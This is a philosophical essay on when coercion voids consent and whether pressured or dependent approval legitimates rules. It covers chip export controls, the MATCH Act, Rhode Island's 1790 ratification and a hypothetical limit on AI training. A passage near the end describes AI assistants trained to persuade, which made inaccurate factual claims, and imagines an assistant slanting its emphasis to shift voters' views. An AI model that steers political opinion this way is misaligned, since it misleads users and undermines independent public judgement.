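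Jetten draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He calls the bill unnecessary because of existing agreements, treating the earlier understanding as a settlement that the United States should respect. That may also go too far, since a government can agree to one set of controls without ruling out stricter ones later. It would help to know whether, in January 2023, the three governments discussed future changes.

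The facts have also changed since then. Chinese firms bought about 15% of the equipment ASML sold in 2022 and 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that the stock of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. Some of these machines help make AI processors for Huawei. These changes are a serious argument that the 2023 controls no longer achieve the aim the allies endorsed. Šefčovič's reply that nothing leaks through European controls misses part of the complaint, which is about sales and repairs that those controls allow.

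However, only about 40% of the chips made by pushing older machines this hard are usable, compared with a normal 80%, and an analyst at the broker Bernstein says that Chinese manufacturers can't shrink their circuits any further with their current tools. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that stricter controls would speed up China's development of its own machines. The Dutch can therefore share the aim and reasonably doubt that the bill would achieve it.

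The United States can present all this to the Dutch and Japanese governments, and the bill requires it to negotiate with them first. But new evidence that they *should* agree doesn't show that they already have. In 2026 there is no need to guess whether the Dutch would agree, since they have said no through their ministers, their parliament and a letter from their cabinet. If they give way once the bill becomes law, their earlier willingness to cooperate won't show that they did so for their own reasons.

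It would also be hard to infer from 2023 that the Dutch and Japanese governments would accept a limit on AI training. They agreed then to restrict sales to a military rival of their ally, whereas a training limit would restrict their own laboratories to guard against a danger not mentioned in any of the controls.

### The country that never agreed

China bore the main burden of the controls and rejected them from the start, filing a complaint against the United States at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The Netherlands and Japan could agree only to restrictions on their own companies, however willingly they joined. Agreement among the three governments did not amount to China's consent, as Simmons's doubts about majorities would suggest.

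It would also be hard to argue that China would have agreed under fair conditions. A government might accept a limit that protects everyone from a dangerous technology if its rivals accept it too, but it has little reason to accept one meant to keep its armed forces and industry behind theirs. The controls also have a human-rights purpose. People whom the Chinese police track with the help of advanced chips might well welcome the controls for that reason, whatever their government thinks, but nobody asked them either.

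No one asked the many other people whom stricter controls would affect, either. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type common in cars and household electronics. Hindustan Times warns that China could not expand this production without new DUV machines, and that supplies would tighten. Buyers in countries outside the dispute would then pay more.

China has since copied the American method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking machines, made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The rule also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, so it closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called the policy a power grab.

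The following month China suspended the measure for a year, and the United States suspended a recent rule that had extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China agreed to this truce, but the truce did not cover the October 2022 controls, which stayed in force.

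## Threats, offers and agreement won by economic pressure

If the MATCH Act becomes law and the Dutch government then adopts the controls the Act calls for, Washington will be able to say that the Netherlands agreed. The coalition could say the same of country B if B accepted the limit on training to keep its supplies. B's vote to join could authorise the limit from then on, assuming nobody had pressured B. If B was pressured, whether its vote authorises the limit depends largely on whether B accepted an offer or gave in to a threat, and it is often hard to tell whether economic pressure is an offer or a threat.

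### Which baseline?

Compared with the baseline, a threat makes refusing worse, while an offer makes accepting better. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat, because a passer-by who keeps her money would normally keep her life too. A shop that asks $100 for a coat is making an offer, because a customer who refuses goes home without the coat.

In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick described a case in which the baseline is much harder to choose. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can expect, which is the usual beating, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, which is no beating at all. Nozick suggested that when these baselines differ, we should use the one that the person receiving the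 proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

Nozick also imagined a drug dealer who has always sold to an addict for cash and now demands that the addict beat somebody up instead. The addict would prefer the usual sale, so by Nozick's rule this is a threat too, although the dealer had no duty to supply him. Harry Frankfurt doubted that the expected course of events is a good guide to what counts as a threat. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, he pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt suggested comparing a proposal with what would happen if the person making it contributed nothing. By that test the slave owner is making a threat, because nobody would beat the slave without him, while the merchant is making an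 offer, because his customers would otherwise have no goods.

Frankfurt's baseline favors the coalition, because B would not have the coalition's input without the coalition. But suppose a pharmacist has taken a patient's money for insulin and then demands another $500 before she hands it over. Although the patient would have no insulin without her, she is surely threatening him, because she owes him the insulin.

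A rough test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* is that people usually want to receive offers but not threats. This test also fails in the slave's case, since he may welcome any chance to avoid a beating.

### Wrongful proposals and bad alternatives

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) gives a two-part test for whether a proposal is coercive: it must be wrongful, and it must leave the person receiving it no acceptable alternative. A proposal is usually wrongful because refusing it would leave her worse off than she has a right to be.

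Pressure invalidates consent only if the proposal is wrongful and the person has no acceptable alternative. If a surgeon tells a patient that he will die unless she amputates his leg, he has no acceptable alternative, but his consent is valid because she has done nothing wrong by telling him. If a man threatens to break a woman's umbrella unless she sells him her house, his proposal is wrongful, but her consent is valid because she could have let him break the umbrella.

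By this test, a lawful offer doesn't coerce someone just because she is desperate, though it may still exploit her. In an English case of 1903, a ship was dragging her anchors towards another in bad weather, and the master of a tug refused to throw a rope for less than £1,000. The captain agreed. The court later refused to enforce the price and awarded the tug £200, without denying that the captain had wanted a rescue. If the coalition took advantage of B's need for chips to make B pay the whole cost of the limit, a similar remedy might be to keep the agreement but share the cost.

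Simmons is stricter, because he holds that an unfair bargaining advantage can invalidate consent even without a threat. B's agreement could therefore pass Wertheimer's test but fail Simmons's.

In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) asks whether an employer coerces a worker who must take a badly paid job or starve. Nozick had said no, because employers act within their rights. Zimmerman objects to making coercion depend on rights. In his main example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and offers him a miserable job there. A second owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, gets to the beach first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks that both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland.

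If the coalition stopped selling the input to B and also persuaded every other supplier to refuse, it would be more like the kidnapper than the second owner. But a company can also deprive people of alternatives by selling something so good that its rivals go bankrupt, and few would call that coercion. It is hard to explain the difference without saying that the kidnapper had no right to do what he did.

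Zimmerman is right that relying on rights has a drawback. If a threat is wrongful only because the person making it has no right to carry it out, then the Dutch must show that the United States has no right to control Dutch machines before they can call the MATCH Act coercive.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* points out that most philosophers since Nozick have explained coercion by how it changes the victim's situation. The alternative is to start with the coercer. In B's case, this would mean focusing on the coalition's power to close B's laboratories, whatever B could have expected beforehand. But a court that enforces a fair contract also has power over the loser, so power alone doesn't show that anyone has acted wrongly.

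A right to do something does not always include a right to threaten it for any purpose. Sanchez, a commentator, discusses someone who threatens to tell a drinker's spouse about his embarrassing behaviour. The threat seems less objectionable if the aim is to make him control his drinking than if it is to get his money, even though the speaker might be free to tell the spouse either way. Similarly, the coalition might be entitled to refuse to supply B with chips for a dangerous training run, but not to demand B's vote at the United Nations in return for them.

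### Void consent and weak evidence

Whether pressure voids an agreement is a separate question from whether the agreement shows approval. The amputation patient's consent is valid, but it is very little evidence of whether he approves of the hospital. If a robber forces a woman to sign a petition she was already on her way to sign, her signature is void even though she approves of the petition.

In the earlier calculation, B's joining raised an observer's estimate that the limit was worthwhile from 50% to 75%. Suppose B would now lose its chip supply if it refused, so the probability of B joining rises from 60% to 98% if the limit is worthwhile and from 20% to 90% if it isn't. If B joins, the observer's estimate should rise only to about 52%.

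However, pressure makes a refusal more informative. B's refusal would lower her estimate to about 33% without the threat to its supply, but to about 17% with the threat, because a country that refuses despite such a threat probably has strong reasons.

None of these figures depends on whether the pressure was wrongful. If the coalition gave B $50 billion for joining, B's agreement would be equally weak evidence of what B thought of the limit. But the payment would not void the agreement, so the coalition could enforce it. A wrongful threat is worse for the coalition because it removes B's authorisation as well as weakening the evidence. B could still confirm the agreement once the threat was gone, much as a victim of economic duress in English contract law can choose to keep the contract.

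### Rhode Island in 1790

Rhode Island was the last of the original 13 states to ratify the US Constitution. Tran reports that it had prospered under the Articles of Confederation, the earlier agreement among the states. The Articles gave each state one vote and required all of them to approve any change. Rhode Island depended on trade, earned revenue from its own import duties and had blocked a national import duty in 1782. It sent no delegates to the convention that wrote the Constitution. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states' rights, 11 attempts to ratify the Constitution or even hold a state convention failed.

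By the spring of 1790, the 12 states other than Rhode Island had a working federal government. According to Voteview, a database of congressional votes, the Senate voted 13 to 8 in mid-May for a bill to keep out Rhode Island's goods and demand money from the state. In the House, John Page of Virginia compared the bill to the Boston Port Act, which Britain had used to close Boston's harbour in 1774. The House had not passed the bill when Rhode Island's convention ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32 on 29 May.

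Rhode Island could have expected to go on trading with its neighbours, so the bill was a threat by that baseline. The moral baseline depends on what the other states still owed Rhode Island. The Articles gave the people of each state the privileges of trade in every other state, so Rhode Island was entitled to that trade if the Articles were still in force. If they had lapsed, the United States owed Rhode Island no more than it owed any foreign country. The 12 states had left the Articles without the unanimous approval the Articles required, and it seems unfair that they could end their duties to Rhode Island this way.

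The bill's supporters could reply that importers might use Rhode Island to avoid federal duties. That risk would have been a good reason for customs checks at the border, but the bill's embargo and demand for money went much further. So the case for calling the bill wrongful is fairly strong.

It is less clear that Rhode Island had no acceptable alternative. Thirty-two delegates were prepared to hold out, and the others faced pressure besides the embargo. The Mises Institute's *Conceived in Liberty, Volume 5*, a libertarian history that sympathises with Rhode Island's resistance, reports that Providence, the main city, had announced it would secede from the state until the state ratified. Newport and other towns threatened to follow. The book suggests that Rhode Island might have survived the embargo if that had been the only pressure. If the delegates gave in mainly to Providence, the pressure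 came from their own citizens, which is a weaker reason for treating the ratification as void than pressure from outside.

The vote is poor evidence that Rhode Island approved of the Constitution, because it would have been a tie if one delegate had changed sides. In the text they adopted, which appears in Teaching American History's *Rhode Island’s Ratification*, the delegates wrote that they had "seriously and deliberately considered the present situation of this state", which may have been a polite reference to an embargo. The 11 failed attempts are probably a better guide to what most of the state had wanted.

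Under Wertheimer's test, the ratification was therefore probably valid, but only because Rhode Island may have had another option. The state's later conduct, such as electing members of Congress, is a better basis for federal authority there, even if long reliance on the union also shaped that conduct.

### What the law says

International law treats military force and economic pressure differently. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as reproduced by AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states, makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Article 51 covers personal threats against a state's negotiators. The convention has been in force since 1980 and has 118 parties, according to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States has signed but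 not ratified it.

During the negotiations, a group of mostly developing countries wanted article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well. Western governments feared that this would make too many treaties open to challenge. The United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties instead adopted a separate *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion*, which condemns such pressure and deplores its past use. The conference attached the declaration to its Final Act rather than the convention, so it doesn't make a treaty void. If B signed a treaty accepting the limit because it feared losing its chips, B would probably be bound.

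Pressure can still break some other rule. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo against Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, because a state may stop trading with another unless a treaty or other specific obligation forbids it. But the Court also held that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship and commerce that the two countries had signed in 1956.

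The European Union takes a broader view of coercion in its Anti-Coercion Instrument. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), economic coercion exists where a country outside the EU applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or abandon a particular act. The measure must also interfere in their "legitimate sovereign choices". To decide whether this has happened, the EU considers:

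- how severe, broad and lasting the measure is, and how much pressure it creates
- whether the country has a pattern of such interference
- how far the measure intrudes on an area of EU or national sovereignty
- whether the country has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised
- whether it seriously tried, in good faith, to settle the matter through international coordination or adjudication first

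The regulation's preamble gives peace and security, human rights and the environment as examples of legitimate concerns. A real danger from AI would probably qualify, so a coalition trying to prevent a catastrophe would have a better defence than one protecting its own companies. The preamble also asserts that serious economic coercion is unlawful when it is meant to make the target do something that is within its sovereignty and that it has no duty to do. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's lenient view of the embargo on Nicaragua.

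The European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a measure, and the EU's governments then normally have ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether the measure is coercion. The EU can demand that the other country stop the measure and repair the injury, and can restrict trade in response if talks fail. This procedure does not make an agreement void. The EU also judges its own case, as the coalition would if it decided that its limit was fair.

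### An exemption for allies

American pressure on the allies has not always come as a threat or an offer. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan newsletter amuse on X, describes how the United States tried to stop ASML from sending one of its most advanced machines to China during Trump's first term. The machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister. American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. If the assessment changed Dutch minds, that was persuasion, but the evidence came from a powerful ally, and it is hard to know how much that mattered.

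The United States went beyond persuasion in December 2024 by extending its licensing rule to foreign chipmaking equipment while exempting allies with comparable controls. We can classify this exemption in three steps.

The expected baseline depends on the date we measure from. Before the new rule, Dutch companies did not need American permission for most of these exports, so a rule that applied to any ally without its own controls made refusing worse for the Netherlands. Once the rule existed, an exemption gave the Netherlands something to gain by accepting. The United States could therefore turn the same proposal from a threat into an offer just by announcing the rule a day before the exemption.

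The moral baseline depends on whether the United States was entitled to require licenses for Dutch exports. It has a good claim to decide whether an American company may sell ASML a laser next year. It has a much weaker claim over a machine that ASML built in the Netherlands from parts it already owned. A shop can refuse to sell a man more paint, but it can't forbid him to sell a fence he has already painted. If the United States was entitled to the control, the exemption was an offer. If it wasn't, the exemption resembled the slave owner's promise to skip a beating, though with far less at stake.

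Finally, Wertheimer's test depends on what alternatives the allies had. ASML could not easily give up American parts, which made refusal difficult. But the Dutch and the Japanese adopted their own controls in 2023, before the exemption appeared, so the exemption can't explain why they adopted them. It mostly gave them a reason to keep those controls.

### A deadline backed by unilateral controls

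The MATCH Act is easier to classify by what the allies can expect. They have an exemption now, and the bill would take it away unless they adopted stricter controls by a deadline, so refusing would leave them worse off than they are now. They also plainly wish nobody had made the proposal. The Dutch government said the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

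The bill's supporters could answer that the exemption was a favour, and that withdrawing a favour is no more a threat than raising a price. This answer works only if the United States had the right to impose the controls from which it exempted its allies. The text that the bill's sponsor offered in April, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, allows officials to use several methods, including restricting how foreign companies use essential American components and claiming jurisdiction over the allies' machines directly. Refusing to supply new components would be closer to a hard bargain, while claiming authority over a Dutch machine would be closer to a wrongful threat.

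American diplomats would be making a threat, not just giving a warning, even if Congress had set the deadline and they couldn't change it. They would be speaking for the United States, which is one state and controls whether it carries out the threat. Similarly, a robber's accomplice isn't an innocent messenger just because his partner has the gun.

The allies would have little choice about the result. If the Netherlands adopted the controls, Dutch officials would normally refuse licences for sales to the listed factories. If it didn't, the United States would try to stop the same sales. Unless the Dutch defied Washington, they would mostly be choosing which government blocked the sales. They might not have even that choice, because the April text says only that American officials "may" lift their controls after an ally complies. Dutch adoption under these conditions would be almost no evidence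 that the Dutch thought the controls wise.

The bill fits the EU's definition of economic coercion closely, since it threatens a trade measure to make member states pass particular rules. The United States could point to its security concerns and to the 240 days of negotiation in the April text. But the EU could reasonably doubt that the negotiations would be a serious attempt to settle the matter, because the bill fixes the result in advance. That period may be too short even for a willing ally. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explains that Japan and the Netherlands couldn't simply agree to join new controls, because both would need extensive work by their legislatures. It also suggests that foreign governments may be warier of an order from Congress than of a negotiated arrangement.

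The bill does leave room for an actual offer, since it would require officials to report within 120 days on any "additional incentives needed" to encourage allies to adopt the controls. If the United States paid for some of ASML's losses, the payment would be an offer even if the deadline remained a threat. But if the threat was wrongful, adding a payment wouldn't change that or make the agreement valid.

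### Chips on security conditions

On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the department would monitor compliance. The approvals followed US agreements on AI with both countries.

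The American Bazaar, a news site, reports that the United States had previously opposed direct exports to such companies because it feared the technology would reach China through the Gulf. The companies could therefore expect to get no chips, so the approval made them better off and was an offer by the expected baseline. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that the UAE's ambassador welcomed the approval as a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership".

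Someone could use the situation before the United States restricted these sales as the baseline, and argue that it took away the companies' access and then offered it back with conditions. The United States would then look a little like Zimmerman's kidnapper, but the comparison succeeds only if the restriction was wrongful. The chips were American products that nobody had yet sold to these buyers, so the United States had a much better claim to withhold them than to control Dutch machines. The conditions also addressed the reason for withholding the chips, unlike a demand for cash from a man who drinks too much.

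The right to withhold exports has limits, though. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to restrict exports with licences or quotas, with some exceptions, including one for essential security interests. That exception gives the United States a serious defence if the danger of diversion was real, but if the danger was only an excuse, the United States was withholding a sale that it had promised not to block. The department's statement that the approvals will promote "continued American AI dominance" makes this harder to judge.

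The deal was probably a valid agreement to the conditions attached to those chips, but it didn't authorise the United States to regulate other computers in the Gulf. It also didn't show that the buyers liked the conditions, since they might have put up with a lot of paperwork to get 35,000 chips.

The coalition could make B a similar offer by selling its input only to laboratories that report large training runs and stay below the limit. B's acceptance would authorise the coalition to enforce those terms, provided that the coalition was entitled to refuse the sale. The terms would not cover chips that B already owned.

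A monopoly may weaken that entitlement. Even Nozick, who gave property rights great weight, denied that the owner of the only waterhole left in a desert could charge whatever he liked. B can live without very large models, so the coalition's position isn't as extreme. But if B's hospitals needed chips that couldn't be made without the coalition, cutting off the hospitals because B's laboratories had broken the limit would be much harder to defend than refusing chips to the laboratories.

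The coalition could also give up its entitlement by making a promise. Suppose it had guaranteed B a steady supply for ten years in return for B abandoning plans for its own equipment industry. If the coalition threatened in the fourth year to cut off the supply unless B accepted the limit, it would be in much the same position as the pharmacist who has already taken the patient's money.

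## Endorsement that depends on the rule-maker

Country B might give in to the coalition at first and later, when nobody is threatening it, sincerely come to believe that the limit on training is a good idea. But if B depends on the coalition for its computers, its defence and some of its information, the coalition's power may have produced the approval that the coalition now cites to justify itself.

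### The circularity argument

The objection to relying on such approval has four steps:

1. B's endorsement supports the coalition's right to set the limit only if it is independent evidence that the limit is good, or a free act of acceptance.
2. B endorses the limit because of the coalition's power.
3. An endorsement that exists because of someone's power is neither independent evidence nor a free act.
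4. So B's endorsement doesn't support the coalition's right to set the limit.

The argument comes mainly from the philosopher Bernard Williams. His *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) starts from the axiom that might does not make right. If one party coerces another and also claims that the other would be wrong to fight back, it is claiming authority and owes a justification. The coalition goes beyond refusing to sell B an input and claims this authority when it announces that nobody in B *may* train a large model. Williams's critical theory principle adds that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if it exists only because the coercive power being justified produced it.

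*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) explains why such acceptance is circular, using an example from Williams's earlier work. Instructors teach people that their social system is just, and people trust the instructors because that system gives them authority. They have no independent way to check whether the system is just or the instructors are trustworthy. B's ministers would be in a similar position if they believed the coalition's 4% estimate because certain experts endorsed it, and trusted those experts because the coalition had accredited them.

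Power can also produce the evidence that seems to justify it. The political theorist David Beetham makes this point in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), where he argues that legitimacy depends on more than what people believe. If a country keeps women out of universities, for example, few women will have the qualifications for high office, and men can then cite this as a reason to exclude them. Similarly, after ten years under the limit, B would have hardly any engineers with experience of making large models safe. The coalition could then say that B can't be trusted with large models, and B's own ministers might agree.

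Beetham still gives consent some role. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy* lists expressed consent as one of his three criteria for legitimacy, along with obeying established rules and justifying those rules by shared beliefs.

### What counts as "produced by" power

The third step is the weak one, because an endorsement can depend on someone's power in very different ways. Suppose the limit alarms B's parliament enough that it funds its own study of large models, and the study convinces it that they are dangerous. The study would not have happened without the coalition's power. But the parliament changed its mind because of what the study found, and the study could have found the opposite.

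Enoch gives the example of a kidnapper who locks a man in a room for years with little besides a piano. The man comes to love playing it, and still does after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice and led to his love of the piano, but that love seems to be entirely his own.

Williams thought his principle was sound but admitted that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" someone's acceptance. He considered a society where women have subordinate roles and hardly anyone protests. If the beliefs behind those roles are a device for keeping the stronger group in charge, the lack of protest means little. He was less ready to condemn the society if everyone, strong and weak, shared the same mistaken beliefs. By this standard, B's approval looks better if the coalition's ministers plainly believe in the danger and keep their own laboratories below the limit. But their sincerity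 would not make the 4% estimate more accurate.

Aytac argues that the principle also discounts some acceptance that doesn't result from domination. He imagines a ruler whose discrimination against outsiders makes insiders feel so attached to her that they accept any justification she gives. Her power has produced their acceptance, but she has not coerced them. Aytac would therefore discount people's acceptance only if the ruler exercises the power, directly or indirectly, over those same people.

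Aytac's revision matters for the coalition's own citizens, some of whom may support the limit mainly because it holds a rival back. On his view, the coalition doesn't dominate these citizens, though their loyalty is hardly evidence that the limit is wise. The revision doesn't help the coalition with B, because the coalition does exercise its power over B.

### Brainwashing and good upbringing

An obvious reply to the circularity argument is that all beliefs have social causes. Parents restrict their children and also teach them the values that later lead them to approve of the restrictions. If this makes the children's approval worthless, hardly anyone's approval of anything is worth much.

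Theories of later consent face this problem. Carter counted even a disposition to consent afterwards, so a theory like hers has to exclude dispositions produced by brainwashing. Chwang discusses a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into consenting to what he has done to them. If a victim had an opinion beforehand, Chwang thinks it surely counts for more than the later one. Children who grow up in a cult never had an earlier opinion, so for them he looks at how the consent came about. Brainwashing causes consent by bypassing a person's rational processes, whereas a pedestrian who is pulled back from an unsafe bridge still has to decide for himself whether to consent. Chwang leaves open exactly which causes of consent are acceptable.

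In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), Ronald Dworkin set similar limits on manufactured endorsement. He thought later endorsement could redeem some coercion. Parents who make a child practise music can expect her to be glad of it one day, and if she never is, she has lost little. But her endorsement must be genuine, which it isn't if someone has hypnotised, brainwashed or frightened her into it. And even a change that a person endorses doesn't improve her life if the way it was brought about made her less able to reflect on its merits.

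Dworkin was writing about what makes a person's life go well rather than who may rule her, but both of his points apply to B. A limit that lasts for years does much more harm than piano lessons if the approval never comes. If B's officials stop discussing alternatives because they fear losing their chips, the coalition has made B less able to judge the limit on its merits.

### Wanting less because less is available

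Power can change what people want without anyone brainwashing them. Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are probably sour. Philosophers call a preference like this adaptive because it changes to suit what is available.

Enoch warns against seeing adaptive preferences everywhere. He imagines a teenager whose first choice of career is composer, followed by philosopher and then lawyer. She finds that she has too little musical talent and chooses philosophy. Her preferences haven't adapted, since she always preferred philosophy to law. They adapt only if she convinces herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could write great music.

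If B concentrates on small models because it can't have large ones, it may still think the limit is a mistake. Its preferences have adapted only if it would now turn down large models even if the coalition allowed them, and would do so because it hasn't been able to have them rather than because it has learned something new about them.

Enoch thinks adaptive preferences are often irrational in one respect, because they respond to the benefits of having the preference and not to the merits of the thing itself. He compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered money for believing it. Adapting can still be sensible, since a country that longs for what it can't have may be wasting its energy. But B's loss of interest wouldn't be evidence of whether large models are worth having.

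Enoch thinks injustice can stop a preference from being a person's own, but this kind of irrationality doesn't. He describes a woman who starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need, in a society that has taught women to do this. She may identify with her choice completely, which Enoch takes to show how deep the oppression goes. He thinks her preference is not fully hers, because a social order that violates her rights has shaped it. The fox's preference doesn't have this defect, unless the grapes were his by right and somebody took them away.

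If Enoch is right, the coalition can't use B's approval to show that it did B no wrong, because the value of that approval depends partly on whether the coalition wronged B by imposing the limit. Enoch adds that an injustice makes approval less valuable even when more important considerations outweigh the injustice, so B's approval may be defective even if the danger was real and the coalition was right to act. The defect is smaller if the injustice was slight, or if it did less than other causes to shape B's view.

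### Three tests

At least three tests can separate good upbringing from manufactured approval. The first, which follows Chwang, is whether the influence left people's reasoning intact. The other two are whether people would still approve if they learned how their approval arose, and whether they would still approve if they had a real alternative.

| Source of the approval | Is reasoning intact? | Would approval survive learning its origin? | Would approval survive a real alternative? |
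|---|---|---|---|
| Good upbringing | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Brainwashing | No | Perhaps, if it was thorough | Perhaps, if it was thorough |
| Censored news | Yes | Probably not | Probably not, if the alternative includes other news |
| Grapes out of reach | Partly | Probably not | Probably not |
| Lifelong oppression | Often | Unclear | Unclear, and it may take years to find out |

A test that checks only reasoning is too easy to pass. A newspaper reader may reason well from the facts she has, but if a censor chose those facts, her conclusions will tend to suit the censor.

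Learning the origin of a belief is closer to what Williams had in mind. In a passage that Aytac quotes, he wrote that a person who discovers that somebody's power is the sole reason she accepts a moral claim has no reason to go on accepting it. The word "sole" matters because a belief can have other support. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them, but learning this gives them no reason to doubt it, since plenty of evidence for it doesn't depend on teachers. The test is less reliable for a loyal cult member, who may know exactly how the cult trained him and be grateful for it. His answer wouldn't mean much until he had spent some time away from the cult and had some contact with its critics.

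Whether people would still approve if they had a real alternative is the hardest question to answer by imagination alone. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, reports that Williams asked whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. Answering that requires guessing what they would have done, which is also the problem with hypothetical consent. It is better to give people the alternative and see what they do. This is rarely possible with a whole society, but a coalition that controls the chip supply could do it fairly easily.

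### Relying on the coalition for chips, cloud services and security

Suppose B buys 90% of its advanced chips from the coalition, keeps its tax records on computers that a coalition company runs, and relies on the coalition's navy to protect its shipping. B's government now announces that it supports the limit.

Dependence can make B's ministers consider it too dangerous to say that they think the limit unwise. This is much the same problem as a one-off threat, except that nobody has to make the threat. Dependence can also change the ministers' judgement, so that they come to think the limit wise and feel no pressure at all.

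An anonymous survey of B's officials could help to tell these apart. If the question was whether the limit was wise, rather than whether B should support it, ministers who were only being careful could admit their doubts. But officials whose judgement had changed would give the same answer in private as in public, so the survey couldn't show what they would have thought without the dependence.

The first kind of dependence can turn into the second. Laurin's studies suggest that people tend to rationalise what they feel stuck with. Institutions can change in a similar way without anyone rationalising. If analysts who criticise the limit never get promoted because their reports cause trouble with the coalition, then in ten years most people in B's ministry will like the limit. Each of them may have reasoned carefully, but the ministry will have filtered out the people who would have disagreed.

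The coalition could offer B a real alternative by guaranteeing its chips, cloud services and naval protection for five years, whatever B decides about the limit. It could place a reserve of chips with a neutral country to make the guarantee believable. If B still supported the limit, fear of losing these benefits would no longer be a good explanation. If B withdrew its support within a month, that would suggest its earlier support had depended on that fear.

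A guarantee would do less to undo a change of judgement. For that, B would need analysts whose careers don't depend on good relations with the coalition, and perhaps a study by a country that depends on neither side.

Dependence doesn't make every endorsement worthless, however. The Dutch government objected loudly to the MATCH Act even though ASML needs American parts. A dependent country's support for a rule is better evidence if the country has objected to some of its supplier's other rules.

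### Asking the coalition's AI systems

B's public may depend on the coalition in a less visible way. If most people in B use AI assistants built by companies in the coalition, many will ask those assistants whether the limit is a good idea.

Experiments suggest that conversations with AI systems can change political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that increased their persuasiveness also tended to make those claims less accurate. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, studied conversations about elections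 in the United States, Canada and Poland, and also found that the models relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong, rather than on psychological tricks.

People respond to reasons in this kind of persuasion, so it mostly passes the test of reasoning and is quite unlike brainwashing. The danger is closer to that of censored news, because whoever trains the system can affect which reasons people hear. The researchers in these experiments told the models to persuade people, so the results show what such systems can do. They are not evidence that ordinary assistants argue for their home governments' AI rules.

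An assistant could change B's decision without saying anything false. In the earlier example, B agrees to the limit once it gives the coalition's estimate about 66% of the weight. If an assistant always explained the coalition's 4% in detail and mentioned B's 0.4% only when someone asked, it might well raise the weight a voter gives the coalition's estimate from 50% to 70%.

A large majority in favour of the limit would then be weaker evidence than it looked, however many people were polled, because people who have all consulted the same system are no more independent than experts who all had the same training.

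Whether this also amounts to domination depends on who knows about the slant. Aytac thinks that a state dominates people when it uses censorship to keep information from them, because it knows what it is hiding and they don't. The coalition would fit this description if its officials had asked the companies to play down B's estimate. But the officials may use the same assistants and have picked up the same one-sided view. Nobody would then be deceiving anyone, and Aytac would probably not call it domination. B's approval would still be equally poor evidence, and the coalition's confidence in its own limit would be poor evidence too.

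The companies could publish the instructions and training policies that affect how their systems discuss the limit. Pollsters could then tell people in B about any slant and ask them again. Researchers could also randomly assign volunteers in B to use assistants from different countries for a few months, then compare their views. If 65% of those using the coalition's systems favoured the limit and only 45% of the others did, B's government should be wary of citing the 65% figure. The 45% figure might also be biased, since the other assistants could have their own slant.

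### Who may discount B's approval

The circularity argument can itself be used to overrule people. Enoch notes that dismissing a person's choice because her preferences are adaptive may deny her the final say. If outsiders told B that its approval wasn't really its own and excluded it from the scheme for that reason, they would be taking the decision away from B again. If B's approval is doubtful, the coalition has reason to claim less on the basis of it, but nobody else gains the right to decide for B.

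B can also remove some of the doubt on its own. Enoch allows that a person can make a preference her own even if it first arose from injustice, perhaps by understanding how she came to have it and then endorsing it. He admits he doesn't know exactly what this requires. For B, it might mean finding a second supplier, paying for its own study of the danger, and holding a new vote after a public debate about how much the coalition had influenced the first one.
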